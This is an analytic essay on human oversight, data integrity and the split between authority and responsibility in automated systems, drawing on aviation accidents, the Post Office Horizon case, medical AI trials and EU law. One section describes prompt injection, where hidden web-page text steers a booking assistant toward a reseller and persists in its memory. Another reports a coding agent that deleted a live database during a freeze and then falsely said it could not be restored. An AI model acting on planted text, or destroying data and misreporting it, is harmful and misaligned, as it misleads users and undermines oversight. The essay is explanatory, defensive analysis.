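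The assistant's arguments could instead help the traveller if they persuaded her mainly when it was right. The finding that true and false claims were about equally persuasive gives reason to doubt this, but it comes from policy debates. The traveller knows more about her own plans than most people know about UK policy, and AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more (5.4 points versus 7.0). The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which a travel company need not do. However, a company that trains its assistant on users' approvals may unintentionally make it persuasive, as Mitchell and colleagues' feedback loop suggests.

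The effects on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters for elections, but it does little to help the traveller, because an approval takes only a moment and the airline gives no refunds.

Designers could limit how much an assistant argues. It might give its reasons once, briefly, and treat a refusal as final unless the traveller asks for more or new information arrives, such as the cancellation of every later flight. The AI was less persuasive when its messages were limited to human length, but a strict limit could also leave out a fact the traveller needs. The assistant should therefore be able to warn her that refusing means a night at the airport, without adding a long list of other reasons to accept.

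### More trust or calibrated trust

The best argument for increasing trust is that some people reject systems that would serve them better than their own judgement. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study lost money by ignoring the model, so they benefited from anything that made them more willing to use it. But this argument also supports calibrating trust, since the participants' trust was too low. More trust would only harm the trusting traveller, who already approves nine out of ten bad bookings.

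Razin and Alexander point out that companies that sell systems have a reason to prefer raising trust to calibrating it, because calibrated trust may mean fewer sales. Raising trust is also easier, since a small adjustment, an explanation nobody reads or a long, fluent argument may do it without improving the system or the user's judgement.

To calibrate trust, a designer should measure how often users rely on the system too much or too little, and test whether their trust responds to evidence. In a simulation with no real bookings, one group could use the normal assistant and another a version that makes more mistakes. If both groups approve bookings equally often, their trust does not depend on how well the assistant performs. The designer could then try a change, such as displaying the assistant's confidence, and keep it if it reduces over-reliance without causing a larger loss from under-reliance.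 *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends testing with people early in development and later using the same simulators to teach operators what a system can't do.

Such training would help the traveller only if she could recognise the risky cases. For a connection, her main clue is the assistant's own estimate. Passengers should make about 85 of every 100 connections that it rates at 85%. If they make only 60, a traveller who adjusts her trust to match the estimate will rely on the assistant too much, and she will have no way to tell this from the request.

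## Data integrity: whether the record can be believed

Passengers might miss more connections than the assistant predicts because its model is overconfident or because its timetable is out of date. If the timetable is out of date, a traveller who checks the estimate against it will find nothing wrong. Premise (5) is that users' corrections do more good than harm only if the records they and the system use are sound. Unsound records affect authority as well as accuracy, because someone who supplies a false record can determine a decision that the traveller formally makes.

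### The parts of data integrity

Data has integrity when it is accurate, complete, traceable to its source and not improperly altered. It can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

| Part | How it could fail for the flight assistant |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The timetable says 8.40 for a flight that now lands at 8.55 |
| Completeness | The fare rules leave out the charge for a checked bag |
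| Traceable origin | The assistant's memory contains "prefers early flights", and nobody can tell who put it there |
| Protection from improper change | A reseller changes "no refunds" to "refundable" after the airline has published the fare |

In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security), the security researcher Bruce Schneier distinguishes a narrow sense of integrity, that nobody has tampered with the data, from a broad one, that the data stays correct from collection to deletion. In the broad sense, a breach can happen without an attacker. He compares this to a website that leaves personal data exposed, which has breached its users' privacy even if nobody looked at the data.

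Privacy and integrity can fail independently. A thief who copies the traveller's passport number violates her privacy but leaves the record accurate. If a booking site swaps two digits of the number before encrypting it, the stored number is wrong even though it is private.

Data integrity also differs from model accuracy. A model that predicts connections perfectly from correct arrival times will still mislead the traveller if the arrival times it receives are wrong. Retraining can fix a model that misjudges connections from correct data, but it can't fix wrong arrival times.

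Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer use a wider definition in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security. It covers how systems process data. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. The definition also covers unexpected uses of data, such as a smart speaker building advertising profiles from family conversations. The speaker example is closer to privacy, since the profiles could be accurate.

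### Two people, one bad record

Suppose the assistant and the traveller each judge whether a connection is long enough, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Now suppose that 5% of the records they share would mislead anyone who relied on them. Both are wrong in all of those cases, and in 1% of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%.

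The table adds two variations, and shows how often the pair are wrong when they agree.

| Records | Both wrong | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| All sound | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Shared, 5% misleading | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Shared, 5% misleading, but the traveller never misreads a sound record | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Separate, each misleading in 5% of cases | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Reading the records perfectly hardly helps the traveller, because some of them are wrong. Checking a second source helps much more, even if it is just as unreliable as the first, provided their errors are independent. An airport app that copies the airline's data would not count, because it would repeat the airline's errors.

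Log-odds weighting would count the shared error twice, and training the assistant on the traveller's approvals would count it a third time.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and failures of management and oversight. The automatic system involved in both crashes, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Every 737 MAX had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. According to a fact sheet from the committee, a failure of that sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes.

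Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the first crash, of Lion Air flight 610. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) found that the two sensors already differed by about 21° during the take-off roll. The flight recorder stored the difference, but the cockpit did not display it. The sensor disagreement warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one lacked.

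Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, the usual sign of an approaching stall, although his instruments showed that the aircraft was fairly level and relatively fast. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The captain kept control by countering each command with the electric trim, which adjusts the tail. He then handed over to the first officer without telling him how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little and could not stop the descent, even when he pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force.

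The first officer had looked for a second source by asking the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft itself, so it was not an independent check. The radar could calculate only speed over the ground, not the speed through the air that he needed to check.

One bad sensor could make MCAS keep reversing the captain's decisions. The pilots were in command and could have stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, as the crew of the previous flight had done. But the manuals did not mention MCAS, and the previous crew's log entry left out the shaking column and the unwanted trim.

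Comparing the two sensors' readings would probably have prevented this. Two sensors cannot show which of them is wrong, but MCAS could have stopped when they disagreed and displayed the reason to the pilots. World of Aviation reports that the FAA has since required MCAS to use both sensors.

A poor maintenance record may also have kept the fault hidden. An engineer had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash and said that it passed its installation test. The procedure required him to write down the angles, but he had not, and KNKT found that the photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. A later trial by Boeing and US investigators indicated that the test could have revealed a 21° error. KNKT could not establish whether the original test had succeeded, because it could not trace the origin of the test record.

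### Missing airspeeds on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the automation on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris detected bad data and handed the aircraft to the pilots, unlike MCAS, which kept acting on bad data. The pilots lost control of the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

The aircraft measured its speed in three separate ways, so its computers could normally reject a faulty reading by comparing it with the other two. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigators, ice crystals probably blocked several of the probes at once. When the computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, they disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and switched to a control mode without the usual stall protection.

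The pilot flying said he had the controls. Eleven seconds later his colleague said they had lost the airspeed readings. The pilot flying had already begun to raise the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The pilots held authority during those minutes, but their displays made it hard to use. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The pilots were shown a stream of messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none about the computers having rejected the speeds. The flight director, a pair of green bars that shows a pilot how to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. BEA suggests that its return made it look trustworthy, when following it may have meant doing the opposite of what would end the stall.

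The stall warning could mislead the pilots even more. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers discarded the angle-of-attack readings. The warning depended on those readings, so it stopped, just as it would have if the stall had ended. By then the aircraft was so deeply stalled that lowering the nose brought the readings back and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

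The BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning for cases like this, and review whether the flight director should return without the crew's agreement and whether the stall warning should work at very low speeds. A message about the speeds might not have been enough, because the pilots identified the loss of speed readings within seconds and still did not start the procedure for it, which neither co-pilot had practised in flight at high altitude. A safe handover would have required a clear reason for it and a crew trained to take over.

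### Computer evidence in the Post Office trials

In 1999, the UK Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent contractors, counted their cash and compared it with the total in Horizon. If Horizon's total was higher, the Post Office generally treated the difference as their debt. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

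The cash count was an independent check, and it had shown that either money was missing or the record was wrong. The Post Office's rules largely excluded the second possibility. From 2005, subpostmasters could not mark a shortfall as disputed in Horizon. They could pay it or accept it for later settlement on screen, but if they disagreed with it, they had to ring a helpline.

English law also favoured the computer record. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that computers were working unless there was evidence that they were not. The accused were free to produce such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it. In 2007, the Post Office won a civil case against Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He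 represented himself, and the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, so both the record's accuracy and its origin were in doubt. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

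Subpostmasters signed the accounts, the Post Office chose whom to prosecute, and judges and juries decided the cases, all relying on figures that only Fujitsu could fully examine. More honesty from the accused would not have helped, since many had already given honest accounts.

The Post Office defended Horizon as robust, meaning that it was nearly always right, but its overall reliability is weak evidence about the cases that reach a court. If 12,000 branches produce accounts every month and one account in 10,000 contains a false shortfall, the system is right 99.99% of the time and still creates about 14 false shortfalls a year. Those accounts are much more likely than the others to lead to an accusation.

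A better rule would require anyone who relies on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults and the log of who changed the data, and then to show why the disputed figure is right. In a branch, a button marked "I dispute this" would have given some of the same protection years earlier, if it had suspended the debt and sent the case to someone with access to the logs. In early 2025, the UK government asked for evidence on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

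### Text that passes for an instruction

An AI agent can take in a false record from almost any source. A language model receives the user's request, web pages and tool results as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Someone can therefore plant a sentence in a web page, email or file that the model treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Schneier on Security classes both prompt injection and the 737 MAX's faulty sensor as failures of input integrity.

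Suppose someone hides text in a hotel's web page to tell AI assistants that guests must book through a certain reseller. A traveller never sees the text, but her assistant reads it, recommends the reseller, tells her the hotel requires it, and asks for her consent. She makes the final decision, but she bases it on information a stranger planted. If she asks the assistant to check, it may return to the same page.

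The hidden text can come from a site the traveller did not choose. Wu and colleagues point out that other companies build many of an agent's tools, and that these tools can load unvetted material from the internet. An instruction can also outlast the visit because agents accumulate compromises in their chat history and stored data, according to another post on Schneier on Security. If the assistant saves "always book through this reseller" as a preference, it may apply the rule to trips long after the page has gone.

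Training a model to ignore suspicious text may reduce the problem, but a designer can't rely on the model to recognise every case. Controls outside the model are more reliable. Ordinary software could refuse any payment to a company not on the traveller's list, whatever the model had read, and the web page could not change that list.

### Where data came from and what an action did

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. With one, the traveller could see that the claim about the reseller came from the hotel's page, not its booking terms. Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend digital signatures, which let software confirm who issued the data and that nobody has altered it.

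A signature can show that a reading came from a particular sensor and hasn't been altered, but not that the reading is correct. If the faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 had signed its readings, the signatures would have been valid even though each reading was wrong by 21°. Schneier and Ottenheimer therefore also recommend several different inputs that can be checked against each other. These checks can expose unintentional errors that signatures don't detect, so the traveller may need both.

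Even a sound record can go out of date between a decision and an action. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* proposes that people approve one exact action in one exact situation, and that software check the situation again just before acting. If a fare has risen from £340 to £390 since the traveller approved it, the assistant should stop and ask again. In the lecture's example, an approval also expires after 15 minutes, and a person's absence never counts as permission.

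After an action, the software should check the reported result against the actual state of the system. The lecture describes an incident in July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database of records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a declared freeze on changes. The agent then claimed that the data could not be restored, but a restore worked. The user would have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent.

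If a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight, the reply "Booked!" is an account of this kind. A better check would retrieve the booking from the airline and compare the name, date and price with what the traveller approved. This would catch a failed payment or a ticket for the wrong day, but not an error in the airline's own system. To catch that, the traveller would need a source outside the system, such as an agent at the desk.

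### When a system should give up authority

Satellite navigation has a formal rule for when data is too unreliable to use. An aircraft's receiver calculates its position and a protection level, a distance that the position error is extremely unlikely to exceed. Each phase of flight has an alert limit, the largest acceptable error. If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, the crew must get a warning within a set time, even if the position is correct.

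The limits depend on the phase of flight. International standards allow a horizontal error of 3.7 km in cruise over land, with up to five minutes to raise the alert. On a precision approach to a runway, they allow 40 metres and six seconds.

Satellite navigation receivers can partly check their data by comparing signals from different satellites. They need four satellites to fix a position, a fifth to detect that one is wrong, and a sixth to identify and ignore the faulty one. MCAS had enough sensors to detect a fault, but its designers did not use them to do so.

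A flight assistant could follow the same pattern. Suppose two timetables list arrival times 15 minutes apart for the same flight. The difference hardly matters for a three-hour layover, so the assistant could book the flight under the traveller's standing rules. For a 50-minute connection, it should stop, show her both times and hold the seat while she checks which is right. Air France 447 suggests that the alert should also state the reason and come while the person still has time to act.

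The comparison with satellite navigation has limits. Engineers can calculate a protection level because they have studied how satellites and receivers fail, but nobody can put a similar bound on what a planted sentence might make a language model do. Forged satellite signals can also deceive a receiver if they agree with one another. An overcautious assistant would keep interrupting, which would add to approval fatigue.

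### Draft EU rules for medicine factories

Regulators have begun to write some of these ideas into guidance. The EU's draft Annex 22 covers AI in the manufacture of medicines, where a model might inspect vials for particles of glass. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input.

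Its data rules require manufacturers to test a model on data they did not use to develop it, and to control and log access to that data. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model unless they work with a colleague who hasn't seen it. The answers used to score the model must also be highly reliable, which may mean having several experts or a laboratory confirm them. Otherwise a model could score well by reproducing mistakes in those answers.

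Under the draft, manufacturers should also record the model's confidence where appropriate and consider having it return "undecided" when confidence is low. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision, it must define that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the person's performance as it would for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

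This treats human review as a process that can fail, which fits the evidence on approval requests. But a reviewer who sees only the photograph given to the model cannot find a particle hidden by a dirty lens. A manufacturer would have to give some reviewers the vial itself to find out how often that happens.

None of this is in force. The European Commission opened a three-month consultation on 7 July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. In meeting notes from February 2026, the European Medicines Agency counted about 1,300 comments and expected a final document by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Scilife, a software company, reports that under its work plan the agency aims to send the text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, but that no adoption date is confirmed. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October,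 still describes the 2025 text as a consultation draft.

The rule on generative AI is the most likely to change. The draft says manufacturers should not use language models in critical applications, and that qualified staff must be responsible for the output of any used elsewhere. Many respondents wanted restrictions based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a type of technology. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the ban and arranged a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

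## Authority and responsibility in aircraft, clinics and workplaces

A manufacturer that follows the draft Annex 22 would have to define what its human reviewers are responsible for, that is, what they must answer for. If a reviewer must answer for a vial of medicine but sees only a photograph of it taken through a dirty lens, she is responsible for something she cannot control.

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to do something and another is responsible for the outcome. This breaks the widely held principle that whoever answers for a decision should have the power to change it. Blaming people for what they could not prevent is unfair, and it does little good because the people who could prevent the next mistake have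 no reason to change anything. The mismatch also creates work, because the responsible agent has to monitor the other one.

An organisation can remove the mismatch between authority and responsibility by giving the responsible person more power, or by holding those who already have power responsible for how they use it. The five premises do not mention responsibility, so responsibility is a separate reason to give someone a say. It can also be a reason to withhold a say, if having one would only make that person someone to blame.

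### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling system's water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the cooling water level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off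 the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the front page of the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she argues that blaming them draws attention away from the control room's designers and from the managers, who had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and had cut corners on valve tests.

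Her more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided that Uber had no criminal liability, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

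Uber's safety driver bore some of the blame, since US accident investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its safety drivers attentive, and people are bad at watching a car that nearly always drives itself. Blaming one party need not reduce the other's blame, so Uber could have been held responsible without excusing the driver.

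Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects misplaced blame mostly right after a well-publicised accident. Her evidence is a handful of famous cases, so it shows how blame can shift to an operator but not how often it does.

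### Limits a pilot can and cannot exceed

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and give them final authority over it. In principle, pilots therefore have the power their responsibility requires, but how much they have in practice depends partly on the aircraft.

In a modern Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Under the usual control rules, called Normal Law, the computers enforce hard limits. Holding the stick fully to one side will not roll the aircraft beyond 67°, and pulling it fully back produces as much lift as the wings can safely give without stalling. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. If the pilot banks beyond about 35°, the controls push back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

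Hard limits help most when there is no time to be careful. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling, whereas a pilot without this protection has to judge by feel, while frightened, how far to pull without stalling. A hard limit also stops a disoriented or panicking pilot who might push through a soft one.

The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive with about twice the load the aircraft was designed to take, which damaged it badly, but everyone on board survived. Hard limits might have prevented that recovery, though they might also have prevented the dive. Soft limits also let pilots feel, through pressure on the controls, that they are close to a limit.

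Hard limits also depend on accurate data. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers pitched the aircraft down twice to prevent a stall that was not happening, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. After a similar incident with frozen sensors on another Airbus in 2014, European regulators told crews in such cases to switch off two of the three air-data units, which makes the computers drop the limits. Pilots can therefore remove a hard limit if they know how and have time.

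When the computers lose reliable data, they may remove the limits, as they did on Air France 447. The crew then gets full authority when the instruments are least trustworthy. Boeing's preference for giving pilots final authority did not help the crew of Lion Air 610, the first 737 MAX to crash, whose manuals did not mention the system that kept lowering the nose.

Accident statistics cannot settle the choice between hard and soft limits, because serious accidents are rare and the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways. The principle about responsibility favours soft limits, or at least an easy way to remove hard ones. But passengers might reasonably prefer a hard limit that prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, if it saves more lives. In that case, the manufacturer should answer for what the limit does, since it has taken that part of the decision away from the pilot.

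### Delegating authority but not responsibility

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State, thinks aviation has allowed authority and responsibility to become separated. In a 2026 talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), she said a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. The automation can act freely, while the pilot must notice subtle problems and take over at once, often in situations that pilots rarely practise.

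Pritchett blames much of this on the fact that most automation cannot detect that it is reaching its limits and signal for help, so its supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong. She wants automation that reports what it is doing and why, describes its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp, and signals for help in time. She would also automate dull jobs such as routine radio calls and leave more of the flying to pilots.

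She says that people are poor monitors, citing a 1951 report from the US National Research Council. Neogi and colleagues read the same report more narrowly, as saying that people are poor *passive* monitors. The narrower reading gives designers an option other than no longer asking people to monitor. If people fail mainly when they have nothing to do, a designer can give them a more active part, such as some of the flying.

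Pilots are also better at using their authority than accident reports suggest. Pritchett says that about 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, which crews usually handle quietly. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots intervened and prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. These figures show that crews often need to do something that no designer planned for, but they cover only successful interventions, so they don't measure how often pilots make things worse.

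Certification can hide a mismatch between authority and responsibility. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. US rules for airliners require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene, but Neogi and colleagues note that these rules are based on the assumption that the aircraft is a tool. They may fit poorly when, for instance, a new electric aircraft automatically switches to hovering below a certain speed and the pilot has to keep checking whether it has done so.

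### Who reads the mammogram

Swedish breast screening divides authority more successfully. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which ran from April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the system also gave the radiologists decision support. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined whether a second did.

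The table combines figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

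| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an early analysis of the first 80,033 women showed 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

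The latest trial of AI-supported mammography screening was designed to test whether it was no worse, and the 12% fall in interval cancers, roughly 82 cases against 93, was not statistically significant. Some coverage overstated this result, including ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which says that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers is much stronger.

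The MASAI trial gives good reason to think that a machine can decide well how many radiologists should read each examination. But the trial compared whole arrangements, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much from the decision support. A woman whose cancer scores 4 also loses the second reader who might have caught it. *Performance across different versions* reports that, in Norwegian data, the older version of the software, which MASAI used, gave about 13% of the cancers found at screening a score below 10. If a single radiologist misses one of these cancers, she is the obvious person to blame, but the screening programme decided that she should read the examination alone. The trial supports that decision, and the programme should be responsible for it.

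Other programmes could let the AI refer cases for discussion but not reduce the number of readers. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if both had cleared it. This triple reading did better than conventional double reading, but it does not save the second radiologist's time.

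### Doctors with a chatbot

Adding AI to a doctor's work can achieve much less if the work isn't redesigned. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians written descriptions of difficult cases. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

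| Who diagnosed the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Doctors with GPT-4 did not score significantly differently from doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored significantly higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 therefore missed much of the benefit it could have given them. However, the researchers had written a careful prompt for the GPT-4-only condition, and the doctors received no training in using GPT-4. The cases were also tidy summaries, each written after someone had examined a patient.

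This result is awkward for the principle that authority should follow responsibility. The doctor has the final say because she answers for the diagnosis, but in these cases patients would apparently have done better if she had deferred to the AI. One response is to let the AI decide and hold the hospital responsible. Another is to train doctors and redesign the work, as the MASAI researchers did with screening. Written cases alone are not enough evidence to justify the first, particularly since someone would still have to notice when the summary given to the AI was wrong.

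### Denials of care and dismissals

In the MASAI breast-screening trial, the radiologists and the women they screened both wanted cancers to be found. But when an insurer or employer uses software to make decisions about people, the person with a say in those decisions may work for someone who gains from bad decisions.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each diagnosis with the treatment and flagged mismatches, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine care. A doctor had formally approved every denial, but 1.2 seconds is too little time to open a patient's file and judge it.

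In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of rehabilitation an elderly patient will need. They alleged that the company overrode doctors' judgement and that patients won about nine in ten appeals. UnitedHealth says it uses the program only to guide staff, not to decide coverage. But the news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep stays within 1% of the program's estimate, so an employee who disagreed with the estimate risked missing her target.

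The appeal figure may overstate the error rate across all denials, because the patients who appeal may have the strongest cases. The lawsuit also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. An appeal can override a denial only after it has been made, and it suits frail people poorly because it takes time and effort when they need care immediately.

Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own medical history. In September 2026, the state banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated management, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025.

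How much a ban on firing by AI alone protects workers depends on what a manager has to do for the decision to count as hers. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for low productivity. A manager who sees only the score can either agree with the software or overrule it on a guess. If she can also see that he spent two weeks training new staff, has an hour to look into it, and won't miss a target by keeping him, she may save his job. A law that requires a manager's signature but none of these conditions would mainly make managers take the blame for the software's mistakes.

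### European law on automated decisions

European courts have already had to consider when human involvement in a decision counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

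The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve everything. Three rulings have narrowed the loophole or strengthened the rights that go with the rule.

- **Uber and Ola drivers (2023).** Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.
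- **SCHUFA (2023).** A bank refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.
- **Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025).** A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not do.

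The SCHUFA ruling assigns responsibility based on influence over a decision rather than job title. If a bank almost always refuses people with low scores, whoever computes the scores has most of the authority, and the ruling holds them responsible for it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles people to enough information to contest a decision, which corresponds to one of the conditions for an effective vote.

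Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead protects people through an overseer, who is usually someone other than the person affected. Makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim, quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a police database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority.

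On paper, this covers much of what makes oversight effective. It does not yet bind anyone, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Making overseers aware of automation bias may also do little, because knowing that they tend to agree with a machine does not give them the time or information they need to disagree.

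### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, so the policies provide a false sense of security. In a passage that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, he writes that they "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the underlying problems.

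Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that wrongly flags one honest claimant in twenty as a fraudster. The office might have to abandon the program if it had no human reviewer, but adding one lets it promise that a person makes every final decision, and the program goes into use. If the reviewer catches as few mistakes as Anthropic's testers did, nearly all the wrongly flagged claimants lose their benefits, and the office can blame the reviewer.

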